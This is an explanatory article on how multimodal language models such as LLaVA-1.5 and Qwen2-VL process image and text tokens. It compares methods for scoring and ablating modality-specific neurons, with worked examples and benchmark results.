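# Modality-specific neurons in multimodal language models and their concentration in shallow layers

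## How text and images pass through one language model

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text, and sometimes audio or video, and answers in text. Each kind of input is called a modality. For example, a user can give the model a photograph of a parked car, ask "What is the number on the licence plate?", and get the number back. Most of these models consist of an ordinary language model with an image encoder attached to its input. After the encoder processes the photograph, its output and the question pass through the same layers and weights of the language model.

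That sharing leaves open whether some of the network's neurons serve only the photograph and others only the question. A neuron is a unit that produces one number for each piece of the input, and a fairly small language model contains several hundred thousand of them. In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) used the term modality-specific neurons for those that serve only one modality, and looked for them in two models, Qwen2-VL for images and video and Qwen2-Audio for sound. Most of the neurons they selected were in the shallow layers, the ones nearest the input. They also argued that most information stays with the tokens of the modality it came from.

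### From a photograph to a row of tokens

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because it is simple and anyone can download it. Newer models far outperform it, but researchers still experiment on it. *Don't Ask the LLM*, a paper on discarding superfluous image tokens, did so in October 2026. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA-1.5 from the image encoder CLIP, the language model Vicuna (7 or 13 billion parameters), and a small network between them called the projector.

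The encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. It produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that the encoder has 24 layers. Information passes between patches inside the encoder, so the vector for a patch showing part of a car's bumper already reflects the car around it.

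The projector converts these vectors to the length the language model uses. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, whose projector was a single matrix $W$ that turned the encoder's output $Z_v$ into $H_v = W Z_v$. LLaVA-1.5's projector has two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a projector that turns 576 vectors of length 1,024, one per patch, into 576 vectors of length 5,120, the length its language model uses. Each output vector has the same length as the vector for a word, but the projector doesn't have to make it resemble the vector of any actual word.

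The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table. It then joins the text and image vectors into one sequence. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) describes the order used in LLaVA-1.5 as a fixed system prompt, then the image, then the user's question. The image takes up almost fifty times as many tokens as a question of a dozen tokens. The successor model, LLaVA-NeXT, also encodes enlarged sections of the picture and can use up to 2,880 image tokens.

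### What one layer does

The sequence now passes through the layers of the language model, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version. Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters a layer. Leaving out normalisation, and folding the layer's several attention heads into one, the layer performs two updates:

$$a_i = x_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

$$x_i^{\text{next}} = a_i + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,a_i)$$

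The first line is attention, which adds a weighted sum of the vectors $v_j$ to token $i$'s vector. Each $v_j$ is computed from token $j$'s own vector $x_j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one over $j$, and the layer computes them anew for each input from how well the vectors of the two tokens match. The second line is the feed-forward block, which multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the token's vector.

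Only the first line contains the index $j$, so only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward block processes each token separately and gives the same output for the same vector anywhere in the sequence. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) bases its experiments on this fact. Blocking attention between two groups of tokens in a layer stops all information from passing between them in that layer.

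Both lines add to the existing vector rather than replacing it. The running total is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever a layer adds remains there until a later layer removes it. This matters a good deal for work on modalities because "text token" is the name of a position in the sequence. At the first layer, everything in that position comes from text, but twenty layers later it may also hold a lot of information that attention brought over from the photograph.

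A neuron, in this literature, is one hidden unit of the feed-forward block. Neuron $n$ multiplies $a_i$ by its own row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and applies $\sigma$. The resulting number $H_{i,n}$ is its activation on token $i$. The whole block then amounts to a sum over neurons,

$$W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,a_i) = \sum_n H_{i,n}\,u_n ,$$

where $u_n$ is the $n$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$. So a neuron always pushes the residual stream along the same line, and its activation sets how far. Setting $H_{i,n}$ to zero deletes that one term and leaves the rest of the block alone, which is why researchers find neurons so handy to switch off.

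Many recent models, including the LLaMA family from which Vicuna descends, use a gated version of this block, in which the neuron's output is the product of $\sigma(w_n \cdot a_i)$ and a plain dot product, $g_n \cdot a_i$. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) count a neuron as activated when the first factor exceeds zero. The second factor may still be tiny, or negative, so a neuron can count as activated while adding almost nothing. The formulas in *MINER* and in the paper by Zhang and colleagues omit the gate, so anyone repeating such a study has to check the code to see which value it recorded.

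Tang and colleagues report about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, or about 11,000 per layer. Over 576 image tokens, these neurons produce roughly 200 million activation values for a single photograph. Any statement about what a neuron "serves" therefore depends on a method for reducing these values to a score.

The image encoder's neurons receive only images, so calling them image-specific would be trivial. Huang and colleagues leave the encoder out partly because they wanted a single set of neurons that receives input from every modality.

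### Why the photograph cannot receive the question

A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. To keep the answer from leaking backwards, its attention step includes a causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If $s_{ij}$ is the match score between tokens $i$ and $j$, the weights are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i}\exp(s_{ik})} \ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for } j > i .$$

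When the photograph comes before the question, an image token in the first layer can add in only vectors from earlier positions, none of which belongs to the question. The vectors that enter the second layer at the image positions therefore contain no information from the question, and the same is true at every later layer. Information can go from the photograph to the question and the answer, as *What's in the Image?* (2024) notes for LLaVA-1.5, but not the other way.

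Because of this, the model represents the image the same way whatever the user asks, which *Seeing is Understanding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies as a drawback. All 576 image vectors are identical in every layer whether the question is about the licence plate or the weather, and so is the activation of every neuron on every image token. Only the later tokens differ, in what information they receive from the image.

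Image tokens can draw on the system prompt because it precedes them, but its text is normally the same every time. In a longer conversation, a second image would follow the first question and could receive information from it. Putting the question before the image lets the image tokens draw on the question, but prevents the question tokens from attending to the image.

Some researchers have changed the mask. Under the ordinary mask, the bottom-right patch can attend to the entire picture, while the top-left patch can attend to no other part of it. Nothing about how pictures work justifies this imbalance. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, though they still can't attend to the later text. Wang and colleagues went further and let image tokens attend to the question during fine-tuning, while keeping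 the ordinary mask for the generated answer. This raised scores by an average of 6.2% across three language models and twelve benchmarks, without adding parameters. The one-way flow of information from image to text is therefore a design choice, and measurements of it in LLaVA-1.5 may not apply to a model with a different mask.

### Where the idea came from, 2021 to 2024

The history starts with neurons that do the opposite, responding to the same concept in more than one form. In 2021, OpenAI described work by Gabriel Goh and colleagues on a version of CLIP in which one neuron responded to a photograph of a spider, a picture of the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. All of these inputs, including the word, reached the neuron as pixels, because CLIP's image side is a vision model.

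Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for multimodal neurons in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text and then frozen. A single linear layer fed it the output of an image encoder trained without text. To test whether that layer translated images into words, they matched its output vectors to the nearest words in the vocabulary and scored those words against the image. The words scored 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors, so the translation had to happen inside GPT-J. They then ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activation on the image patches by its effect on the caption. Switching off up to 6,400 of the top-ranked neurons cut the probability of the caption's main noun by 80% on average, while switching off random neurons in the same layers made hardly any difference.

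Most of their top neurons were between layers 5 and 10 of 28. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, found theirs mainly in the higher layers of LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The two studies used different models and also scored neurons differently. Pan and colleagues measured how strongly a neuron at the last token contributes directly to the output word, which probably favours neurons close to the output.

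The idea of specialised neurons came from research on how models process different languages. Tang and colleagues fed LLaMA-2 and other models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of several languages and recorded how often each neuron activated. They scaled each neuron's rates $p_k$ to sum to one across the languages $k$ and computed the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is low when a neuron activates mainly for one or two languages. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as candidates. When they set the neurons for Simplified Chinese to zero, the 70-billion-parameter model answered a Chinese question in a mix of Traditional characters and English. The language-specific neurons in that model were concentrated near both ends of the network, with about 7,000 in the second layer, roughly 100 in each layer from 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four.

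In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the entropy method to multimodal models, replacing languages with five visual domains, including medical scans, satellite images and scanned documents. The effects were milder here, and manipulating the neurons changed accuracy by at most 10%. Based on how these neurons were spread across layers, they proposed that a model first aligns image features with its word space, then generalises over them, and finally composes a response.

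Four of the five people behind *MMNeuron* also worked on *MINER*, which followed in October 2024 and applied the same question to modalities. Tang and colleagues could label whole texts by language, because a French article is entirely in French. But a photograph with a question combines two modalities in one input, so for *MINER*, Huang and colleagues had to label individual tokens and score each neuron separately on image and text tokens.

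### Three claims to keep apart

*MINER* is the source of three claims that are easy to run together, though each needs its own evidence.

The most basic claim is that modality-specific neurons exist. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports visual neurons, text neurons and multi-modal neurons, along with some that respond weakly to everything. It classifies neurons by how strongly they activate on image and text tokens. But a neuron can respond strongly to images without the model needing it, and the only way to find out is to switch it off. A neuron can also be very important for images and equally important for text. Whether modality-specific neurons exist may well depend on whether "specific" means important to one modality or important only to that modality.

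The existence of these neurons doesn't imply that they lie mostly in shallow layers, since neurons could specialise equally at every depth. The disagreement between Schwettmann's and Pan's groups suggests that a depth profile may depend as much on the score as on the model.

The remaining claim is that most information stays in its token set, meaning the tokens of one modality in a given input. When the photograph comes first, the causal mask stops information from passing from the question to the image, so it remains unclear only how much the text tokens take from the photograph. "Most" can mislead here, because a model could leave nearly all of the image information in the image tokens and still depend entirely on the small part that moved to the text tokens. A licence plate, for example, covers only a few of the 576 patches.

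Huang and colleagues used that example to motivate their hypothesis, and their method depends on it. They score neurons as though attention worked only within each token set. If text tokens absorb image content in early layers, a neuron that responds to a text token in layer 20 may be responding to the photograph, and the label "text neuron" would be wrong. They also interpret the concentration of modality-specific neurons in shallow layers as a sign that the modalities converge there, which is in some tension with the idea that little information passes between them.

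## Dividing the tokens by modality and scoring each neuron

Before calling a neuron important for images, a researcher has to decide which of its activations belong to the image and how to reduce those several hundred activations to one number. Both choices affect which neurons rank highest.

### Labelling the tokens

Huang and colleagues label every token as text, image, video, audio or special. Special tokens are markers that the model's format adds, such as those that open and close a message or the placeholders that reserve room for an image. In the usual implementation of Qwen2-VL, image vectors replace the placeholders, so the same position could count as special or as image depending on when the code reads the label.

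Separating special tokens from text matters because the markers are the same in every conversation, and a question may be only a dozen tokens long. If the markers counted as text, a handful of them would make up a good part of the question's average. Huang and colleagues also tried merging the two labels, and putting all tokens into a single set. They kept the finer split because switching off the neurons selected with it did more damage.

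Scoring neurons over whole samples, as the studies of languages and visual domains did, doesn't work for modalities. In an input with 576 image tokens and 12 question tokens, 98% of the tokens come from the image, so an average over the whole input almost entirely measures the neuron's response to the image. A neuron with an activation of 5 on every question token and 0 on every image token would average only about 0.1.

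Adding up the activations in each token set doesn't work either, because a neuron that is equally active on every token would look 48 times as important for the image as for the question. Video makes the imbalance worse, since it produced far more tokens than text even though Huang and colleagues used similar numbers of samples from each dataset. They therefore score each token set separately and divide by the number of tokens in it.

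The choice of text also affects the scores. The researchers knew of no dataset with images and no text, so they used captioning as an approximation and gave the model the same prompt with every image. The prompt includes four sample captions, all describing a man on a motorcycle or moped. Because the text scores from that dataset come from the same few sentences, a neuron that responds to motorcycles could look important for text. The other datasets for Qwen2-VL have more varied wording: exam questions without images (MMLU), questions about writing in photographs (TextVQA) and questions about short videos (MSVD-QA).

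### Using separate inputs instead

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuPAT*, run the model on two collections of 2,048 samples, one with images and one with text only, and score each neuron on each collection. This means they don't have to label individual tokens. The visual samples come from a dataset for training models to follow instructions about images. The text samples come from four public datasets covering code, mathematics, general instructions and factual accuracy. Both collections use the same chat template, so differences in format shouldn't affect the comparison much.

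An advantage of this design is that image information can't affect the text score, because the text samples contain no images. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, have to assume that little information passes between the token sets. The visual score still mixes the two modalities, since it covers every token in a visual sample except padding, including the words.

The two collections also differ in content, not just modality. A neuron that responds to Python code would appear to be text-specific, though it may respond only to code. One could check this by comparing responses to photographs with responses to written descriptions of the same scenes, which would keep the subject the same.

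The two groups also scored neurons at different stages of training. Jin and colleagues scored them after training had fitted the projector but before it had changed the language model, so their scores measure how a network trained on text responds to image vectors. Huang and colleagues studied finished multimodal models, in which training on images could already have changed what the neurons do.

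### Five scores for one token set

Write $T_m$ for the set of tokens with modality $m$ and $I_m$ for the number of tokens in it, with $H_{i,n}$ again the activation of neuron $n$ on token $i$. Huang and colleagues start with three simple scores:

$$\text{Prob} = \frac{1}{I_m}\sum_{i \in T_m} \mathbb{1}[H_{i,n} > 0], \qquad \text{Mean} = \frac{1}{I_m}\sum_{i \in T_m} H_{i,n}, \qquad \text{Max} = \max_{i \in T_m} H_{i,n}.$$

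Prob is the share of tokens with a positive activation. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A few extreme values can't distort Prob, but it treats an activation of 0.01 the same as an activation of 10. The mean reflects activation strength, though positive and negative values can cancel out. The maximum picks up a neuron that responds to a single patch, such as one showing a licence plate. An average over 576 patches would nearly hide that response.

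Dividing by $I_m$ makes the share and the mean comparable between token sets of different sizes, but it can't do this for the maximum. Suppose a neuron exceeds an activation of 3 on 1% of tokens, at random and regardless of modality. It will do so at least once in 99.7% of images with 576 tokens, but in only 11% of questions with 12 tokens. Its maximum will usually be higher for images even though it responds to both modalities in the same way.

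The other two scores use attention. The reasoning is that an activation may matter more on a token to which other tokens attend. For each token $q$ in the whole input of $I$ tokens, the score called Attn-Q takes a weighted mean of the neuron's activations on $T_m$, and then averages the results:

$$\text{Attn-Q} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{q=1}^{I}\,\sum_{j \in T_m} w_j(q)\,H_{j,n}, \qquad w_j(q) = \frac{\exp(A_{qj})}{\sum_{k \in T_m}\exp(A_{qk})}.$$

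Here $A_{qj}$ is the attention from token $q$ to token $j$. The Attn-K score replaces it with $A_{jq}$, the attention from $j$ to $q$.

This weighting is very weak. The attention values already lie between 0 and 1, and the formula applies a second exponential to them, so no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another. Even if token $q$ gave all its attention to one of 576 patches, that patch would get a weight of only 0.47%, against 0.17% for each of the others. Tokens that the causal mask prevents $q$ from attending to still get a weight. Both attention scores are therefore close to the plain mean, which probably explains why masking the neurons they selected had almost the same effect as masking those selected by the mean.

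Huang and colleagues then combine the five scores in a weighted sum. Their formulas don't put the scores on a common scale first. The share can't exceed 1, but a maximum can be much larger, so equal weights don't give the five scores equal influence.

For each sample, every neuron now has one number per modality, giving a table with $M \times L \times N$ entries for $M$ modalities, $L$ layers and $N$ neurons per layer. The last step sums the tables from all samples without averaging, so a modality that appears in more samples has higher totals. Text appears in all four datasets used with Qwen2-VL, while video appears in only one. This imbalance doesn't affect comparisons between neurons within a modality, but it favours text in any ranking that combines modalities.

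### Three neurons on seven tokens

A small example shows how much the choice of score matters. The input has four image tokens and three text tokens, and there are three neurons to score. Neuron A is slightly positive on the image tokens and slightly negative on the text tokens, which is possible because many current models use an activation function that dips slightly below zero. Neuron B responds strongly to one image patch and to nothing else. Neuron C has the same fairly high activation on all seven tokens.

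| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations on image tokens | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Activations on text tokens | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Share of image tokens above zero | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean on image tokens | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximum on image tokens | 0.1 | 4 | 3 |
| Image mean minus text mean | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

By the share of positive activations, A and C tie for first place and B comes last, even though A's activations are very small. C ranks first by mean activation, and B ranks first by maximum activation. None of these three scores uses the text tokens, so none can show that C's activation is the same for a patch of sky and the word "what". Subtracting the text mean from the image mean shows this by giving C a score of zero, and it ranks B first.

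Combining scores doesn't solve the problem. If each of Huang and colleagues' five scores gets a weight of one fifth and attention is spread evenly, the combined image scores are 2.6 for C, 1.45 for B and 0.28 for A. The combined text score for C is also 2.6, well above the text scores for A and B, so C ranks first for both images and text.

### Counting strong responses in the top samples

For each neuron, the method in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* instead finds the 50 samples that activate the neuron most and sorts each one into one of four classes. Activations are on a scale from 0 to 10.

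- The sample is visual if more than four image tokens have an activation above 2.
- It is a text sample if more than two text tokens have an activation above 3.
- It is multi-modal if it passes both tests, and unknown if it passes neither.

The mix of classes among the 50 samples then shows the neuron's type. If nearly all of them are visual, it is clearly a visual neuron. This rule compares the modalities directly and can classify a neuron like C as multi-modal, which seems right. It also gives examples that a person can look at, which suits the study's purpose of describing in words what individual neurons respond to.

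The thresholds are a matter of judgement, however. They require more tokens for images than for text, presumably because an image has so many more, but they are fixed counts, so five active patches are enough whether the image has 576 tokens or 2,880. A neuron like B, which responds to a single patch, would fail the visual test no matter how strong its response. The 50 top samples also show a neuron only at its most active, so even if all of them are visual, the neuron may still respond moderately to text in thousands of other samples.

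### Entropy as a measure of specialisation

Tang and colleagues devised an entropy score for languages, and Huo and colleagues applied it to visual domains. The score can also compare modalities. For each neuron, the activation rate $p_k$ is the share of tokens of modality $k$ on which its activation is positive. The score is the entropy of these rates after rescaling them to sum to one.

In the example, A is active on all the image tokens and none of the text tokens, so its rescaled shares are 1 and 0 and its entropy is zero. B is active on a quarter of the image tokens and none of the text tokens, so rescaling gives it the same shares and entropy as A. C has shares of one half each and an entropy of $\log 2$, about 0.69, the maximum for two categories. Entropy therefore separates C from A and B, which none of the scores based on image tokens alone can do.

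However, a neuron that is active only on images gets the same score whether it activates weakly or strongly, and whether it activates on most image tokens or one in a million. Huo and colleagues partly address the problem of rare activation by assigning a neuron to a domain only if its activation rate there passes a set threshold. They also gave the model nearly the same amount of material from each domain, about 20 million tokens for LLaVA-NeXT.

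The rescaling is essential because, with the original shares $p_k$, C would get an entropy of zero ($1 \cdot \log 1 = 0$). It would look perfectly specialised, and more so than B, which would get 0.35, even though C is active on everything. The entropy formula printed in the paper uses the original shares, but the text describes the rescaled version, so this is probably a misprint. Anyone who copied the printed formula into code would get wrong results.

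Huang and colleagues criticise both studies for relying on activation probability alone. The criticism is fair with regard to strength, as A shows. But their own scores use the probability from this earlier work without the entropy, which compared one category with another, so they measure specialisation less well than the earlier scores even though they measure strength better.

### Contribution to the output word

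All the scores so far describe a neuron's activations, not their effect on the answer. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, the published version of their 2023 study, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) derive a score from how the model picks its next word. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix with one row $r_t$ for each word $t$ in its vocabulary. It then picks the word with the highest result.

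In the residual stream, that last vector is the sum of the token's original vector $x^0$, the attention outputs $b^l$, and each neuron's activation times its output vector $u_n$. Leaving out normalisation, multiplying by $r_t$ gives

$$\text{score}(t) = r_t \cdot x^0 + \sum_l r_t \cdot b^l + \sum_{l,n} H^{\,l}_{\text{last},n}\,(r_t \cdot u^l_n).$$

Each term in the last sum is one neuron's contribution to the word $t$. Pan and colleagues compute this score for every noun in the model's answer and use it to rank all the model's neurons. The computation needs only values that the model already produces while answering, whereas the earlier method of Schwettmann and colleagues also needs gradients, which take considerably more time and memory. A neuron that pushes the model away from a word gets a negative score, even if its activation is high.

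For a picture of a church, the highest-scoring neuron in LLaVA has an output vector that favours "church", "Church", "churches" and the German "Kirche" and "Kirchen". When Pan and colleagues instead picked the neuron with the highest activation on the last token, it favoured the digit 1, a hyphen and an opening bracket. Across 1,000 images, they measured how similar in meaning the words favoured by the selected neurons were to the words in the answer. For LLaVA, the similarity was 0.794 with their method, 0.652 with the gradient method and 0.236 when they picked the neurons with the highest activations.

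This comparison is somewhat circular, because the product $r_t \cdot u_n$ helps determine both which neurons are selected and which words are used to judge them. Fang, Bi and colleagues left Pan and colleagues' score out of a similar table of neurons and their words in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models* for this reason. The comparison does show that a high activation alone is weak evidence of what a neuron contributes to the answer.

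A more basic limitation of the score as a test of modality is that it measures only a neuron's direct effect at the last token, which is a text token. Suppose a shallow neuron responds to fur at an image token, and attention later carries that information to the last token. The neuron may be indispensable for the answer "dog", but its contribution by this formula is zero because it acted on another token.

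#### Changing the input

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, use the same score to compare modalities. They ask for the same fact about a person or thing in three ways. The first version names it in text without an image, the second shows a picture and refers only to "the person in the image" or similar, and the third gives both the picture and the name. For each version, they list the neurons that contribute most to the answer.

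In the model InstructBLIP, the neuron lists for the text and picture versions had an overlap of only 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. The list for the version with both picture and name had an overlap of about 0.93 with the picture list and almost none with the text list.

That last result is odd if the neurons differ because of where the model gets the name. The third version gives the name in text, as the first does, yet the neurons still change. The presence of any image may be enough to change which neurons contribute at the last token. Adding an unrelated or blank image to the text version would be a simple way to test this.

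Fu and colleagues measure all their neurons, including the "visual" ones, on a text token, by which point attention may already have mixed information from the different modalities. Huang and colleagues would assign the same activations to their text or special category.

#### Changing the output

Fang and colleagues define a neuron's modality by the model's output rather than its input. They studied models such as GILL that can write a sentence about a dog and also generate a picture of one. T-neurons contribute to the word "dog", and I-neurons contribute to the picture.

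For words, they use the same product as Pan and colleagues, but credit each neuron only with the word to which it contributes most. For pictures, they first use a segmentation model to mark the region that shows the relevant object, since a generated picture of a dog may also contain a lawn. A second tool then estimates how much each number in the language model's final vector mattered for that region. If $R$ is the list of these estimates, the direct contribution of neuron $n$ is $H_n\,(u_n \cdot R)$.

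The final score is also meant to account for a neuron's indirect effects. It is the larger of two shares, one based on the neuron's direct contribution and the other on its activation alone. Activation is a rough substitute for measuring indirect effects, since a high activation doesn't prove that later layers use it.

Their T-neurons and I-neurons partly overlapped. In the example of a girl riding a horse, the same neuron in layer 23 ranked first for both the word and the picture. In the example of a dog on a lawn, one neuron in layer 24 ranked first for the word and another in the same layer ranked first for the picture, though both favour the word "dogs".

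### The size of what a neuron adds

Jin and colleagues ask how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, whatever the direction. On token $i$, neuron $n$ adds the vector $H_{i,n}u_n$, whose length is $|H_{i,n}|$ times the length of $u_n$. Their score is a typical value of this length over all the tokens in a collection $D$:

$$s_n(D) = \|u_n\| \cdot \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_{i \in D}\, H_{i,n}^2}\,.$$

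They adapted the idea from a method for pruning language models, which removes weights that make little difference. The score improves on plain activations because it gives little weight to a neuron with a high activation but a tiny output vector, and it counts a strongly negative activation as much as a strongly positive one. A neuron at −3 on every image token would rank at the bottom by all five of Huang and colleagues' scores, even though it changes the residual stream as much as C does.

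The score does not account for the direction of the vector a neuron adds, so a neuron that adds a long vector will score high even if that vector has no effect on later layers. Jin and colleagues describe their groups of neurons as approximations based on responses, not as causal explanations.

They compute the score once for the visual collection and once for the text collection, and normalise the results within each layer. Calling the normalised scores $v_n$ and $t_n$, they then define two quantities:

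$$P_n = v_n - t_n, \qquad I_n = \frac{v_n + t_n}{2}.$$

$P_n$ is the neuron's preference for images over text, and $I_n$ is its overall importance. We can score the three neurons by treating all seven tokens as the visual sample and the three text tokens as the text sample, giving every output vector a length of 1, and skipping the normalisation. B gets a preference of 1.5 and an importance of 0.76. C gets a preference of 0 and an importance of 3. A also gets a preference of 0, because squaring removes the difference between 0.1 and −0.1, but its importance of only 0.1 distinguishes it from C.

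Normalising within each layer stops layers with large activations from dominating, but it also makes the scores unsuitable for some comparisons between layers. Two neurons with a preference of 0.5, one in layer 3 and one in layer 30, stand out equally from their neighbours but may add vectors of different lengths.

A more direct approach would remove each neuron and see what happens. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) defines importance in this way. A neuron $n$ matters for an input $x$ if

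$$\|\text{Model}(x) - \text{Model}_{\ominus n}(x)\|_2 \ge \sigma ,$$

where $\text{Model}_{\ominus n}$ is the model without the neuron and $\sigma$ is a threshold. This includes indirect effects, which the formulas based on the output word miss. Testing several hundred thousand neurons one at a time on many inputs would take an enormous number of runs, though, so scores based on activations remain attractive for narrowing down the candidates.

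### Important for images, or only for images

Most disagreements between these scores arise because being important to a modality is different from being selective for it. A neuron is selective for a modality if it matters much more for that modality than for others. C is important for images but not selective for them, while A is fairly selective but not important.

Huang and colleagues rank neurons by importance and select the highest scorers for each modality. A high text score does not lower a neuron's image score. They note that the number of neurons selected can fall short of the target because the lists for different modalities overlap. A neuron like C would be on every list, and they would still call it "modality-specific". Their results are therefore better evidence that a small set of neurons matters a lot for some modality than that each of these neurons serves only one.

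Selectivity also has more than one reasonable definition. Suppose one neuron scores 10 on images and 8 on text, and another scores 1 on images and 0 on text. The first is more selective if we measure the difference between the scores (2 against 1), but the second is far more selective if we divide that difference by the sum of the scores (1 against 0.11). Jin and colleagues' preference score behaves like the difference, and entropy behaves like the ratio. The ratio seems closer to what people mean by "specific", but it gives misleading results for neurons that barely respond to anything, so it also needs a minimum level of importance.

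The cut-off matters as much as the score. Within each layer, Jin and colleagues select the smallest group of neurons that together account for 80% of the total text score, and do the same for images. About 45% of neurons fall into both groups, 20% only into the text group, 20% only into the image group, and 15% into neither. This cut-off is so generous that each group contains about 65% of the neurons. Two groups of that size chosen at random would share about 42% of all neurons, so the 45% overlap is not strong evidence that most of the important neurons serve both modalities.

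The tiny overlap that Fu and colleagues found should also be compared with chance. The language model in InstructBLIP has about 352,000 neurons, so two random lists of 1,000 would share about three. An overlap of 0.022 means at least 20 shared neurons, so their text and picture lists overlap more than expected by chance, even though they are almost entirely different. The two studies used different models and scores, but much of the contrast between 45% and 2% arises because one selected most of the neurons and the other selected less than a third of a percent.

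Researchers can also test selectivity by intervention, as long as they measure the effect on more than one category. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* looks for shared neurons, the opposite of selective ones, and keeps only those that pass its removal test in every context, for both a text model and a vision-language model. This requirement is strict, since adding a context can only shorten the list. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) looks for neurons selective for culture rather than modality, using only English questions so that differences between languages don't interfere. Switching off the neurons for one culture reduced accuracy on questions about that culture and had little effect on the others. The equivalent test for modality would be to switch off the supposed image neurons and check that the model can still answer text-only questions.

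## Selecting neurons and testing them by switching them off

A score only ranks neurons, so a researcher still has to choose how many of the top neurons to select and test whether the model depends on them. Huang and colleagues select about 2% of the neurons, set their outputs to zero and rerun the benchmarks.

### Four ways to spend one budget

Huang and colleagues select the $K$ highest values from the table of neuron and modality scores, using one of four rules. For example, $K$ might be 11,200 for a model with 28 layers and four modalities (text, special, image and video). That is about 2% of the neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL.

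- The uniform rule takes the top 100 neurons for each modality in every layer.
- The layer quota, which the paper calls LU-MA, takes the 400 highest scores in every layer, whatever their modality.
- The modality quota, or LA-MU, takes the top 2,800 neurons for each modality from any layer.
- The free rule, which the paper calls adaptive, takes the 11,200 highest scores anywhere.

The uniform rule and the layer quota select neurons evenly across layers, so they can't show that neurons concentrate at some depth. The layer quota and the free rule compare image scores directly with text scores, even though a modality that appears in more samples tends to get higher totals.

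Because the lists for different modalities overlap, the final mask in the example could contain from 2,800 to 11,200 different neurons, so 2% is an upper limit. Huang and colleagues don't report the final counts, and some of the masks they compare may be much larger than others.

They chose 2% because masking 1% of the neurons had little effect and masking 5% nearly destroyed performance. The 2% figure is therefore a convenient setting for the experiment, not an estimate of how many modality-specific neurons the model has.

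They also tried fixing the outputs at −0.1 or at the lowest activation instead of zero. A slightly negative value did more damage than zero, but negative values had no effect on randomly chosen neurons. If a neuron normally has an activation of about 3 on every token, even setting it to zero shifts every token's vector by an amount that later layers never received in training. Fixing the neuron at its average would avoid most of that shift and still remove whatever information its variation carried.

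### What happened to the two models

Qwen2-VL averaged 0.56 when intact and 0.24 under the most damaging mask. Qwen2-Audio fell from 0.69 to 0.31. Switching off a random 2% of neurons left Qwen2-VL at 0.89 or 0.90 on a benchmark where it normally scores 0.90. Huang and colleagues report no random-mask results for the other benchmarks or for Qwen2-Audio.

The headline figures are the worst cases. Qwen2-VL had 15 masks, one for each combination of four datasets, and the median mask left the average at 0.41. The average also gives captioning half the weight, because three of its six measures grade the same captions in different ways.

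The table gives the results for six of the masks. The caption column shows how close the model's captions were in meaning to human ones.

| Data used to find the neurons | TextVQA | Captions | MMLU | MSVD-QA | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| TextVQA (images) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| COCO captions (images) | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
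| MMLU (text only) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| MSVD-QA (video) | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MSVD-QA and MMLU | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| MSVD-QA and COCO captions | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The effect of switching neurons off depends heavily on the data used to select them. Switching off neurons selected with MSVD-QA alone cut the average to 0.25, but adding COCO captions to the selection data left it at 0.50. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed captioning prompt, which gives a poor picture of how neurons respond to text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the captions alone also produced a damaging mask, and the combined mask did less harm than either.

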